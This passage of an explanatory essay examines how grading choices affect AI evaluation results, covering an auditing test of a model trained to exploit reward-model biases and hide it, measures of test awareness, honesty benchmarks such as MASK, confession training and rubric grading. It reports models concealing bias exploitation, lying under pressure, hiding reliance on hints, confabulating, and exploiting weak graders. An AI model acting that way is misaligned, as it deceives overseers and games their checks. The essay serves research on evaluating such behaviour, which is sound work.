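A grader can avoid counting claims by checking whether explanations help someone complete a task. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with an auditing test on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. The model had learned from invented documents about a fictional Oxford study that reward models, the programs that score answers during training, share 52 biases. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, including a preference for recipes with chocolate, and to conceal that it was doing so.

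The auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It won only if its report established that the model knew about these biases as a documented phenomenon, not just that the model behaved oddly. According to Anthropic, auditors with an NLA but no access to the training data won between 12% and 15% of the time. Those without an NLA won less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for examining the model's internals.

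Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports using a rubric adapted from earlier work by Bricken and colleagues. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the old rubric gave too little credit to reports that relied on the model's internals instead of its training data, so they added a clause to credit evidence from the internals. Two of them then graded 22 reports by hand, adjusted the rubric until the LLM judge agreed with them, froze it, and applied it to every run.

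There was a good reason for the new clause. An auditor without the training data cannot quote an incriminating document, so the old rubric could have failed a correct report for lacking evidence the auditor could not get. But the clause also rewards the kind of evidence that NLAs produce, and the people who wrote it were testing NLAs, their own method. Other tools could benefit too, since the clause covers any evidence from the model's internals. However, the main alternative tended to reveal individual biases, such as the one about chocolate, and not the idea that they were known flaws in reward models.

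Freezing the rubric stopped the researchers from adjusting it further as results came in, but it did not remove any bias introduced by earlier adjustments. Agreement on the 22 reports used for tuning is also weak evidence of agreement on new ones. Even perfect agreement on 22 new reports would be consistent with a true disagreement rate of up to about 13%, as large as the win rate. However, the judge's mistakes could explain the whole result only if they mostly favoured auditors with NLAs. Grading every report under both rubrics would show directly how much the clause mattered.

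The choice of success measure also had a large effect on the results. NLAs helped auditors find the root cause but did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours they found. The root cause is a reasonable main target because it explains the behaviours, but counting only behaviours would have shown little benefit.

### Counting a transcript if any of 50 explanations qualifies

NLA explanations can also suggest that a model suspects it is being tested, even when the model doesn't say so. To measure this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and generated an explanation for each token. An LLM judge then checked the explanations for signs that the model thought it was being tested. If any of the 50 showed such signs, the whole transcript counted as "aware".

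This rule can catch a suspicion that appears only briefly, which an average over the transcript would hide. But it makes the result depend heavily on how many explanations the researchers sample. If each explanation had a 0.6% chance of qualifying, independently of the others, a transcript would count as aware 6% of the time with 10 explanations, 26% with 50 and 70% with 200. Requiring two qualifying explanations out of 50 would lower the 26% to 4%. Real explanations from one transcript are related, so the differences would probably be smaller, but the percentage would still depend on the rule.

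The same choice arose in the secret-word experiment. Blasi Núñez and colleagues distinguish the share of single explanations that name a word from the share of cases in which at least one of four explanations names it.

The judge also had to decide which explanations showed awareness of being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to exclude explanations that only describe the format of a task. On GPQA, a well-known test for AI models, they counted "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" as showing awareness, but not "Indian chemistry exam format". Another grader could reasonably reject both, because a model can recognise the style of a question without suspecting that it is being tested. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the judge on 97% of them.

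The 50-explanation rule magnifies small errors, so that agreement rate isn't enough on its own. If the judge wrongly accepted 1% of explanations, and its errors were independent, 39% of transcripts with no awareness would count as aware. The researchers therefore also checked ordinary use, where awareness should be rare. Of 50 internal coding transcripts, 2 counted as aware, and both were about designing evaluations. With so few transcripts, the underlying rate could be as high as about 14%. However, Anthropic reports a rate below 1% for Claude.ai conversations that users had allowed it to use for training, so false alarms are unlikely to explain most of the positive results.

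The rates were much higher on tests. Anthropic gives 16% for a test of destructive behaviour while coding and 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. It describes the second figure as the share of problems on which NLAs indicate that Claude is aware of being evaluated. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues are more careful, calling the any-of-50 rule "arbitrary" and recommending that the results be used only to compare tests or conditions. The rule can also miss awareness. In a test that gave the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the NLA measure was lower than the share of transcripts in which the model openly voiced suspicion, apparently because the 50 tokens often fell outside the relevant passage.

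Comparisons are safer because the same grading rule applies to both sides. Besides comparing tests with ordinary use, the researchers altered the model's activations to strengthen or weaken its internal representation of being tested, and the measure rose and fell as expected. They also rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to be more realistic. The measure fell or stayed the same in every case, though some of the drops were small enough to be noise.

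These checks show that the measure responds to something that differs between tests and ordinary use. Šekrst and Geld point out that this could be the artificial wording of a prompt or the format of a benchmark, rather than the model's belief that it is being tested. Grading more explanations by hand wouldn't settle this, because the judge can correctly identify what an explanation claims even if the explanation is wrong about the model.

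## How grading choices affect measured honesty

Models also state in ordinary text whether they know something, what a user asked for and how they reached an answer. Researchers grade these self-reports for honesty, which is agreement with what the model believes or did. This differs from accuracy, which is agreement with the facts.

### True but dishonest, false but honest

Factual precision can penalise an honest answer and reward a dishonest one. Suppose the Aldery ferry made its last crossing in 1973. A model that believes it was 1972 and says so is honest, but it loses points for the error. If it instead says 1973 to please a user who insists on that year, it gets credit for a claim it believes is false. Similarly, a coding model that falsely says it ran the tests is dishonest even if the program would have passed them.

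Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, with the intention that someone accept it as true. They take a model's belief to be the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it towards another. This definition requires only consistent answers, so it can be used without settling whether models have beliefs in the human sense, which researchers dispute. On their benchmark, models trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60), so accuracy tests are a poor substitute for honesty tests.

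An honesty score depends on the grader's decisions about how to count refusals and hedges, which part of the output to read, and what qualifies as an admission.

### Credit for not answering

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) explains that right-or-wrong grading encourages models to guess. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else, including "I don't know", earns 0. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so it beats abstaining whenever p is above zero. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores higher on average than "I don't know". The 2025 version of the paper, by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

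Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple way to reduce false answers on SimpleQA. Each of four leading models answered each question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. This reduced the number of wrong answers from every model, but it also removed some right ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method.

A grader could instead leave refusals out of the denominator, but that rewards models for refusing to answer. The first two rows of the table use SimpleQA results that OpenAI published, and the third row describes an invented model.

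| Model | Abstained | Right | Wrong | Right, as a share of questions answered | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% | 46% | −4 |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% | 24% | −51 |
| Nearly silent model | 98% | 2% | 0% | 100% | +2 |

On ordinary accuracy, o4-mini comes first, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers as gpt-5-thinking-mini. When refusals are left out, the model that answers only 2 questions in 100 gets a perfect score. KnowRL's accuracy rose in the same way, because its model refused nearly everything. A model that gets 90% of its attempts right can raise its accuracy on attempted questions by declining any question it has less than a 90% chance of getting right. Each such refusal raises the average, so the next answer needs a higher chance of being right to avoid lowering it.

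Subtracting a point for each wrong answer also ranks the silent model first in this example, but only because the other two models give more wrong answers than right ones. A model with 60 right answers and 10 wrong ones would score 50 and rank above the silent model.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one 0 and an abstention t, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above t. This is equivalent to giving 0 points for abstaining and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for an error, so a threshold of 0.75 corresponds to a penalty of 3 points. An open rubric prevents the grader from changing the value of an abstention after seeing the answers. But someone still has to choose t and decide which replies count as abstentions.

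A high abstention rate doesn't show that a model is following such a rule. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models on 500 questions. With t at 0.75, they abstained 20% of the time on average. Adding an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that instruction, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have made the models more cautious. The 91% mostly reflects the prompt's wording, but on its own it could be mistaken for a sign that the models abstain when they are likely to be wrong. According to Moon, the four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more as t rose. Even so, at 0.75 and 0.9 they would all have scored higher by never answering.

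Moon also compared two ways of recognising an abstention. An LLM judge looked for replies that did not attempt an answer, while a simple program looked for an abstention phrase in the first sentence. For one model, the judge counted 20% of replies as abstentions and the program counted 1%. In a check of 240 replies from the main experiment, the judge agreed with the checked labels 97% of the time and the program 84%. The program is more predictable, but it misses replies that avoid the question without using an abstention phrase.

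*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) proposes giving credit for abstaining only when a model recognises that it can't answer, not when it refuses a dangerous request under a safety policy. A grader who treats the two alike could mistake a cautious policy for self-knowledge.

### Answers that hedge

Hedges fall between answering and abstaining. When OpenAI researchers asked a model for Adam Kalai's birthday, it invented three different dates. "Sometime in autumn" would have been true, but a grader who expected an exact date might have scored it zero, the same as the invented dates.

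How a grader treats hedges can decide a long answer's score. Suppose the ferry answer had put "possibly" before each of its five false and three unsettled sub-claims. A grader who ignores the hedges gives it 12/20, or 60%, while one who leaves out hedged claims gives it 12/12, or 100%. If the answer had put "possibly" before every sub-claim, the second grader would have nothing to score. Hedging is honest if the model was unsure, but the text alone doesn't show whether it was.

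Asking a model for a confidence rating helps only if the rating refers to the answer. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) instructed 14 models to report a confidence of 0 whenever they gave no factual answer. Depending on the model, this happened in 6.9% to 79.6% of abstentions. Some models instead reported values such as 0.95, which may have expressed confidence in the decision to abstain. A grader who took those values literally would penalise a model for overconfidence in an answer it never gave. The paper therefore compared confidence with correctness only for substantive answers, which avoids this error but excludes abstentions, where a model's awareness of its limits matters most.

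### The request and the answer

Different parts of the same output can suggest different beliefs. Ou (2026), in *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, asked six open models to write haiku on subjects such as cellphones. Ou left the text of the request unchanged but altered each model's activations before it replied, so that it behaved as if the subject were something else, such as quarks. Ou then scored the model's quotation of the request separately from its haiku.

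Without a warning, the models quoted the injected topic in 47 of 48 combinations of model and topic. Ou also tried three warnings. One named the true topic, one told the model to re-read the request, and one said only that something was off. The table covers the four models that produced haiku clear enough to score, with 96 attempts in each row.

| Warning | Injected topic only | Both topics | True topic only | Neither |
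|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Names the true topic | 92% | 5% | 3% | 0% |
| Re-read the request | 77% | 13% | 4% | 6% |
| Something is off | 80% | 10% | 4% | 5% |

Ou's main result is that the injected topic appeared in 90% to 97% of answers under every warning, including haiku about both the injected and the true topic. Counting only haiku about the injected topic alone gives 77% to 92%. A grader who accepted any appearance of the true topic as recovery would report recovery in 8% to 17% of answers, instead of 3% to 4%. The warnings rarely worked under any of these rules, but their measured success rate depends on the rule used.

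Whether a grader scores the quotation or the haiku matters more. Under the warnings, the quotation touched on the true topic in 90 attempts, but in 83 of them the haiku did not follow it. A grader who read only the quotations could count all 90 as successes, while one who read the haiku would count at most 7.

It is also unclear whether these models were dishonest. A model that believes the request was about quarks, says so, and writes about quarks is honestly mistaken under the belief-based definition, because its words match its belief. Its account of the request is still false, which is what matters to someone relying on it. When the quotation and the haiku disagree, the grader has to decide which one shows what the model believed.

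The models' reasoning made grading harder. When warned, they sometimes invented a story in which the user had changed the topic. One reasoned that the user had asked for a haiku about a quark and then "corrected themselves and said antibiotics", though the user had never mentioned antibiotics. In an early round of grading, judges running on Claude Sonnet applied inconsistent labels. Ou reports that a capable model reading quickly could mistake such a story for real recovery.

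Ou fixed this by extracting each haiku with a program, asking a stronger model only what the haiku was about, and checking its labels by hand. This gives the judge much less room for interpretation, but it leaves out the reasoning. Ou had to code the invented stories separately, and a human and an LLM judge agreed on 21 of 24 examples (kappa = 0.59). Ou takes the difficulty as evidence that cheap monitoring would fail. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the stronger judge, because Ou also narrowed the question.

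### What counts as admitting to a hint

Researchers often test whether a model's written reasoning is honest by adding a hint to a question. If the model changes its answer to match the hint, it should state in its reasoning that the hint played a part. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) collected 10,276 cases in which 12 open models had switched to a wrong answer suggested by a hint, and scored the reasoning in each case with the same three classifiers.

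One classifier searched for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested", and found an admission in 74.4% of cases. A second used the same patterns but sent the cases they missed to a panel of three LLM judges, which raised the figure to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4 judged every case itself and found an admission in 69.7%. The gap between the second classifier and Claude Sonnet 4 depended heavily on the kind of hint.

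| Hint | Patterns and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone's suggested answer (sycophancy) | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's own earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Information in the question's metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Improperly obtained information | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| Information from the grader | 80.6% | 77.7% |

In 883 cases with sycophancy hints, the patterns and panel found an admission and Sonnet did not. The reverse happened in 2 cases. In Young's example, a model mentions that the professor suggested B, analyses the problem and says that it "also" arrives at B. A pattern counts the mention as an admission, but Sonnet does not, because the model presents its analysis as the reason for the answer.

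According to the companion study, *Lie to Me* (2026), the panel and Sonnet applied the same standard, which was whether the reasoning depended on the hint. But the panel never saw cases that a pattern had already matched, so in those cases a mention of the hint was enough.

The choice of classifier also changed the ranking of models. Qwen3.5-27B came first with the patterns and panel, at 98.9%, but seventh with Sonnet, at 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. These changes are much larger than those between defensible ways of splitting biographies.

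Which standard is better depends on the purpose. A mention may be enough for an overseer who wants to know that a hint was present. Sonnet's standard is better for measuring honesty, because these models had all switched to the hinted answer, and a model that credits only its own analysis is probably misdescribing what happened. But Sonnet can misread a passage. For example, it generously accepted a reference to the "expected format" as an admission of using metadata. Young had no human labels, so the study shows how much the scores can vary but not which is most accurate. The text alone also can't establish how a model reached its answer.

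### Grading a confession

Developers can also ask a model what it did wrong. In OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), a version of GPT-5 Thinking first answers the user and then writes a separate report on its answer. In the report, the model lists the instructions and goals the answer should have met, assesses whether it met each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements. During training, a separate reward model scores the report on whether the list is complete, the assessment is accurate and the uncertainties are covered. This score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so admitting a failure doesn't lower that reward.

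In one example, a user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model put a word count after each sentence, which made the letter appear to comply, but the first sentence, marked 12, had only 11 words. In its confession, the model wrote that it had not met the requirement.

The format limits the grader's discretion by requiring a verdict on each instruction instead of a general impression of candour. But the model writes the list of instructions, so it first decides which ones count. If it leaves out an instruction it broke, the rest of the confession can still be accurate, and the reward model has to detect the omission to catch the failure.

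OpenAI reports that, averaged across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the probability that the model broke an instruction and did not confess was 4.4%. OpenAI defines this as a share of all answers, including those in which the model followed its instructions. To work out how often the model confessed after breaking an instruction, a reader also needs to know how often it broke one. If it did so in 80% of answers, it did not confess in about 5.5% of those cases, but if it did so in only 10%, it did not confess in 44% of them.

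OpenAI can train a model's confessions without knowing whether its answers complied. It assumes that a truthful account backed by evidence is easier to write than a false one that convinces the reward model. In one experiment that supports this assumption, OpenAI trained a model with a weak grader. The model learned to exploit the grader in its main answers, while its confessions became more accurate. However, the experiments were small, and an account can convince a grader without being true.

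According to OpenAI, most of the unconfessed failures came from confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not noticed its mistake. If so, those were honest errors, and the 4.4% overstates dishonesty. Confirming that would require separate evidence of what the model believed. Confessions also depend on the model knowing what it was supposed to do. In Ou's experiment, self-checks added through the activations never restored the true topic in 24 attempts, though the model was much smaller and had no confession training.

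### Asking for the belief separately

MASK gets this evidence by asking for the model's belief in a separate prompt. Each of its 1,500 examples has a fixed proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. One prompt gives the model a reason to make a false statement about the proposition, for instance by asking for text that serves someone's interests. Other prompts ask about it neutrally three times, and add two indirect questions if it has a yes-or-no answer. MASK avoids pressuring the model with new evidence, because that might change the belief.

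An LLM judge then works out which value of the proposition each reply supports, and a program compares those values. The judge doesn't have to decide whether a reply seems honest. If the model's reply under pressure puts the rate below 5%, but its replies to neutral questions consistently put it at 5% or higher, the program records a lie. It measures accuracy separately, by comparison with the true figure.

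The judge still has to interpret the replies. Under MASK's rules, "some people say" takes no position, while "all scientific evidence indicates" does. The automatic labels matched the researchers' own on 86.4% of 150 hand-labelled examples. As another check, the researchers asked GPT-4o afterwards whether it had lied, and its replies matched the automatic labels in 83.6% of the clear cases.

Honesty scores also depend on how a benchmark counts cases that are neither honest nor lies. MASK's honesty score is 1 minus the share of lies, so evasion and the lack of a consistent belief both count in the model's favour, and a model that evaded every question would score 100%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest lying rate of the ten models in one table, at 26.6%, and therefore scored 73.4%. But no charted model was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. If the score counted only lies and explicitly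 honest cases, Claude's could be at most 63%. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, but the same choice arises with newer ones.

Fixing the proposition also narrows what the benchmark can detect. If a reply is honest about the poverty rate but lies about something else, MASK will not detect the lie. MASK deliberately excludes lies of omission. If a model knew that the landing stage had collapsed and left this out to protect the council, a test of whether the bridge helped to close the ferry would still record an honest answer. MASK does not measure intent in each reply, since its designers built the motive to mislead into the scenarios. It infers the model's belief from the model's other answers, because written explanations of activations are still too unreliable to replace them.

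## Fixing what will be scored before the answer is seen

MASK leaves the judge little to decide because its designers chose each proposition before the model replied. A long answer needs a longer target, usually a list of facts it should contain or a rubric, whose criteria can also cover reasoning, safety or style. A grader who writes the target before reading any answers can't shape it to suit one of them. But someone still has to choose what goes into the target and decide whether an answer meets it.

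### Lists of required facts

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has used lists of facts to grade responses since 2003. *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2024) quotes Ellen Voorhees's original definition of a "nugget" as a fact that an assessor can mark as present in or absent from a response. The assessor lists the nuggets and decides which are "vital", which a good response must contain, and which are "okay", which are welcome but not necessary. The assessor then reads each response and marks which nuggets it contains.

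Language models have made this method much cheaper. *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025) describes AutoNuggetizer, which keeps the two steps but has a language model decide which nuggets each response contains. TREC tried it in 2024 on systems that look up documents before answering. The VeriFact study by Liu and colleagues (2025) also built sets of reference facts to measure what long answers leave out.

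Suppose a grader uses the council's records to draw up a list of facts about the Aldery ferry. The vital facts are the worn-out engine, the bridge and the collapse of the landing stage. The okay facts are the refusal to pay for an engine in 1968, the halving of passenger numbers and the loss of £4,000 in 1972. The ferry answer contains two facts of each kind. The table shows which of the answer's five errors the list reveals.

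| Error in the ferry answer | Revealed by the list? |
|---|---|
| Nothing else of importance closed the ferry | Yes, because the landing stage is missing |
| The ferry lost £9,000 in 1972 | Yes, because the figure doesn't match |
| The council had refused before 1968 | No |
| The bridge stood upstream | No |
| The last crossing was in May | No |

A grader using the list can catch omissions and errors about the listed facts, but not errors that nobody foresaw. Suppose the model revised its answer to mention the landing stage and also invented a fatal accident on the last crossing. Its recall of vital facts would rise from 67% to 100%. The invented accident would count against its factual precision, so a grader who wants to detect both omissions and unforeseen errors needs both measures.

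TREC assessors have long disagreed about which nuggets are vital, and the label can change the score. If another assessor considers the fall in passengers vital and the landing stage okay, the original ferry answer contains all three vital facts and scores 100%. Assessors fixed the early lists before scoring, but they drew them up partly from the answers that competing systems had submitted.

Giving graders the same reference answer doesn't remove disagreement either. In *LFQA-E*, a test of methods for judging long answers, Fan, Ling and colleagues (2026) had annotators pick out the key facts in a reference, look for them in two answers, and choose the better answer or declare a tie. Annotators had to reach 90% consistency on 35 practice items before starting, but their kappa was still about 0.65. The study doesn't separate disagreement about which facts were key from disagreement about which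 answer covered them better.

A more detailed target specifies both the topics and the correct content for each. *ExpertLongBench* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) does this for 11 professional tasks, such as summarising a legal case or writing a clinical note. Experts designed or validated a checklist for each task, with between 5 and 41 items on average. The checklist for legal summaries has 26 items, including the cause of action and the remedy sought, and took experts more than ten hours to write. For each item, one language model extracts the relevant information from an answer, and another compares it with the information in an expert's reference answer.

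This narrow comparison produced high agreement between the judges GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with kappas of 0.81 to 0.89 on four of the tasks. The tested models, from 2024 and early 2025, wrote something relevant to over 67% of the required items, but the best F1 score was only 26.8%. A grader who ticked an item whenever its topic appeared would have given far higher marks. As with the ferry list, a false statement that belongs under none of the checklist's items doesn't affect the score.

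### Rubrics for answers and research plans

For OpenAI's HealthBench, published in 2025, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 health conversations, or about ten per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative values for things an answer should not do. An LLM judge decides which criteria the answer meets, and the score is the total points for those criteria divided by the highest total possible.

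For example, a rubric might give 7 points for telling someone with chest pain to call an ambulance, 3 for asking about medication, and −8 for suggesting that they wait until morning. An answer that does all three scores 2 out of 10. Negative points let a rubric penalise errors, which a list of required facts cannot do, but the physician writing the rubric still has to anticipate each error.

A rubric can also grade a plan, which may contain few claims that can be checked against a source. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) made rubrics for thousands of research goals from published papers. For each goal, Llama 4 Maverick read the paper and wrote 15 criteria, and Claude Sonnet 4 kept the best 10. An LLM judge then checked a proposed plan against one criterion at a time. It counted a criterion as met only if it found no violation of any of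 seven general guidelines, which required, for example, that the relevant part of the plan be specific and free of overlooked flaws.

One goal was to improve the documentation that language models read when they use software tools. Under one of its grading criteria, the method "should prevent overfitting by adaptively determining when to cease modifications". Another requires trial and error modelled on how people learn to use tools. Neither requirement appears in the goal, so a sound plan that took a different approach could lose marks on both. Criteria written from one successful paper are fixed in advance, but they may favour that paper's solution.

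Machine-learning experts who reviewed the rubrics rated 84% of the criteria as at least necessary for a good plan, which leaves between one and two criteria in a typical rubric of ten that they did not. The experts also graded plans by the original model and by a version trained on the rubrics, and their grades differed sharply from those of the LLM judges. On the trained model's plans, the experts' majority verdict matched the majority verdict of three judges for only 45% of criteria, with a kappa of 0.14. When the experts considered a criterion met, the judges usually did not.

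The published agreement rates imply that the experts accepted about 84% of criteria for the trained model's plans and the judges about 30%. For the original model's plans, the figures are about 78% and 25%. The experts accepted a criterion if the plan addressed it, even imperfectly, which probably explains much of the gap between experts and judges. The scores therefore depended heavily on how strictly the grader read a fixed rubric, but both groups scored the trained model about 5 points higher.

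The judges agreed better with one another. Kappa between any two judges was 0.37 to 0.42 on whether a plan fully met a criterion, and 0.57 to 0.63 on the narrower question of whether the plan handled everything the criterion mentioned. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 agreed on 82% of criteria for one set of plans, but their kappa was 0.42 because both rejected most criteria. *PaperGym* (2026), which also grades research plans, reports that the small model Qwen3-8B agreed with the much larger Kimi K2.6 nearly 80% of the time. That figure is hard to judge without the share of criteria each model accepted.

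Fixing a rubric doesn't stop a model from learning to exploit it. Goel and colleagues found that training made plans longer. Length raises scores here, as it does on HealthBench, so they limited plans to 750 words. The plans also gained superfluous details as training went on. After about 120 steps, scores from the judge used in training kept rising but diverged from a stronger judge's scores, so the researchers used the version of the model from step 100.

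The way a grader combines the criteria also affects the score. *Idea2Plan* (2025) sorts yes-or-no questions about a research plan into five sections, calculates the share met in each section, and averages the five shares. Each section is worth 20% of the score, so a question counts for 10% if its section has two questions but only 2% if it has ten.

A pass mark can have a larger effect. For *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), scientists proposed follow-ups to 15 of their own papers and set the conditions each new paper must meet. Nine AI agents then attempted all 15. GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 83.6% of the research-specific criteria. In that same grading, none of its papers met every success condition the scientist had set, but 4 of the 15 met at least 90% of them.

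Requiring an output to meet every criterion also makes its overall grade less stable, because one changed verdict can change the grade. When Lee and colleagues graded 52 papers four times each, Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same verdict every time on 94.9% of the research criteria, but the same overall grade to only 57.7% of papers. GPT-6 Astra was less consistent on single criteria (89.7%) but more consistent on overall grades (86.5%). Someone who compares models only on the consistency of individual verdicts could therefore pick the one with less consistent overall grades.

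### Whether itemising makes grades more accurate

Lists and rubrics let a grader judge one item at a time, but this doesn't always bring the grade closer to an expert's. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, compared several ways of using an LLM judge. The simplest gives the judge the whole rubric and asks for one grade. Another has a language model turn the rubric into weighted criteria and sub-criteria. A third has the judge mark each required element separately and adds up the marks.

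They used four sets of work that experts had already graded: school essays (PERSUADE), responses to harmful requests (HarmBench), answers about biology (BioTAQ) and records of AI agents trying to order DNA (TwistDNA). The table shows the average distance between the judge's grade and the experts' grade, as a percentage of the scale. In each cell, the first number is for the whole rubric and the second for the itemised method.

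| Test | Itemised method | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE | Weighted criteria | 13.4 / 13.6 | 12.9 / 16.7 | 13.6 / 18.0 |
| HarmBench | Weighted criteria | 9.8 / 23.5 | 14.6 / 25.1 | 13.3 / 38.7 |
| BioTAQ | Separate elements | 12.0 / 14.4 | 17.5 / 14.8 | 26.3 / 15.5 |
| TwistDNA | Separate elements | 3.8 / 8.6 | 10.5 / 13.1 | 6.0 / 8.1 |

Grading with the whole rubric produced smaller errors than grading with weighted criteria for all five judges, on both PERSUADE and HarmBench. The difference was small for GPT-4.1 on the PERSUADE essays and large for every judge on HarmBench. Marking elements separately also did worse than using the whole rubric on TwistDNA. On BioTAQ, where a question can have up to 22 required elements, separate marking helped the three smaller judges and slightly hurt GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, but most of those differences could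 be noise because BioTAQ has only 48 answers. Dev and colleagues recommend using the whole rubric by default, and marking elements separately only for small judges or long lists, after checking that this helps.

The report's headline result, that a single rubric cut error by 9 to 25 percentage points, comes from comparing the main judges with weaker ones, GPT-4.1 nano and Prometheus (an open model trained for grading). The weaker judges also used a single rubric, so the cut mostly reflects the benefit of a better judge. The gap between a single rubric and weighted criteria was also about 9 to 25 points on HarmBench, but at most 4.4 points on the essays. The experts had also given each essay one overall grade, which may favour a judge that does the same.

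Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, made a more controlled comparison. An LLM judge received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and labelled the candidate supported, partially supported or unsupported. One prompt told the judge to split the candidate into claims and check each against the reference. Another gave it a whole rubric and told it not to split anything. A third told it to split the reference and check whether the candidate covered each part. The three prompts were equally detailed, and the judge and inputs were the same for each.

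Zhang built the test from three question sets. For TruthfulQA, the bad candidates were common misconceptions. For ASQA and QAMPARI, they contained only about half of the reference's answers. The table gives GPT-4.1's accuracy in per cent. The last two rows cover 60 items that Zhang relabelled by hand.

| Test | Split the candidate | Whole rubric | Split the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 97.8 | 96.8 | 97.3 |
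| ASQA | 56.5 | 72.0 | 93.3 |
| QAMPARI | 92.8 | 99.8 | 99.5 |
| 60 items, original labels | 81.7 | 83.3 | 93.3 |
| 60 items, Zhang's labels | 90.0 | 88.3 | 85.0 |

Splitting the candidate worked badly on ASQA because every claim in an incomplete answer can be true. GPT-4.1 recognised 16% of the incomplete answers when it split the candidate, compared with 87% when it split the reference. The main prompt for splitting the candidate didn't mention completeness, while the whole rubric did, but adding it to the prompt did not close the gap in a smaller test with two Claude models. Splitting the reference used about 28% more tokens than the whole rubric on ASQA.

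This ranking depends heavily on what "supported" means, as the relabelled items show. One candidate gave the date the states ratified the Thirteenth Amendment, while the reference also covered its passage by Congress. The original label was "partially supported", but Zhang judged the answer correct and changed the label to "supported". Nine such changes among 60 items reversed the order of the three methods for GPT-4.1, and splitting the reference came last for all three judges tested with it. The differences were only one to three items, and one person chose the labels. Still, a grader who hadn't decided in advance whether omissions count could defend any of the three methods as the most accurate.

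These results are compatible with Hu and colleagues' earlier finding that splitting helps weak judges and can hurt strong ones. They also show that the best method depends on the purpose. A whole rubric is a good default for predicting an expert's overall grade. Splitting the answer is still necessary for measuring the share of its claims that are true, and splitting the reference is best for finding omissions. Neither study tested whether itemising limits a grader's freedom. Itemising does at least leave a record of each verdict, which gives others much more to check than a single grade does and lets them combine the verdicts in another way.

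### Criteria that change as people read

The main objection to fixing a target in advance is that people may not know what they want until they see some answers. In a 2024 study, *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shreya Shankar and colleagues watched nine practitioners use a tool for building automatic graders. They found that grading outputs helped the practitioners work out the criteria they needed for grading, and called this "criteria drift".

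The ferry list could drift in the same way. Suppose its writer requires an answer to mention the bridge, and then reads one that says, "The bridge opened in 1971 but took few passengers from the ferry." The answer mentions the bridge but gets its effect wrong. The writer would reasonably change the criterion to require the answer to say that the bridge helped close the ferry. The change improves the list, but it also lets the writer adjust the score after seeing the answer.

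Graders can avoid this by revising their criteria on a separate sample of answers and then freezing them, as Anthropic's researchers did with their auditing rubric. This works only if the sample contains the problems that will appear later. If a problem occurs in a share q of answers, the chance that a sample of n answers contains at least one example is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

Anthropic's researchers graded 22 reports by hand. A sample of that size has a 68% chance of including at least one example of a problem that occurs in 5% of answers. For a problem that occurs in 2% of answers, the chance is 36%, and raising it to 95% takes about 150 answers. These figures apply only if later answers resemble the sample, and a new model may make mistakes that no earlier model made.

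Lee and colleagues give some evidence on how much a rubric misses when nobody revises it after seeing the results. Claude Opus 5 drafted the rubrics from the scientists' written conditions, and the scientists made 112 edits to the rubrics and task descriptions before seeing any AI-written papers. Each scientist later read three papers in random order without knowing which agent wrote them. The researchers split the scientists' comments into separate criticisms, then checked whether the rubric covered each one and whether the automatic grader had reached the same verdict.

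| Question put to the scientist | Criticisms | Covered by the rubric | Covered, with the same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the paper achieve the goal? | 41 | 41 (100%) | 41 (100%) |
| What are its major weaknesses? | 133 | 125 (94%) | 104 (78%) |
| Does it match your own paper in quality and impact? | 73 | 55 (75%) | 35 (48%) |

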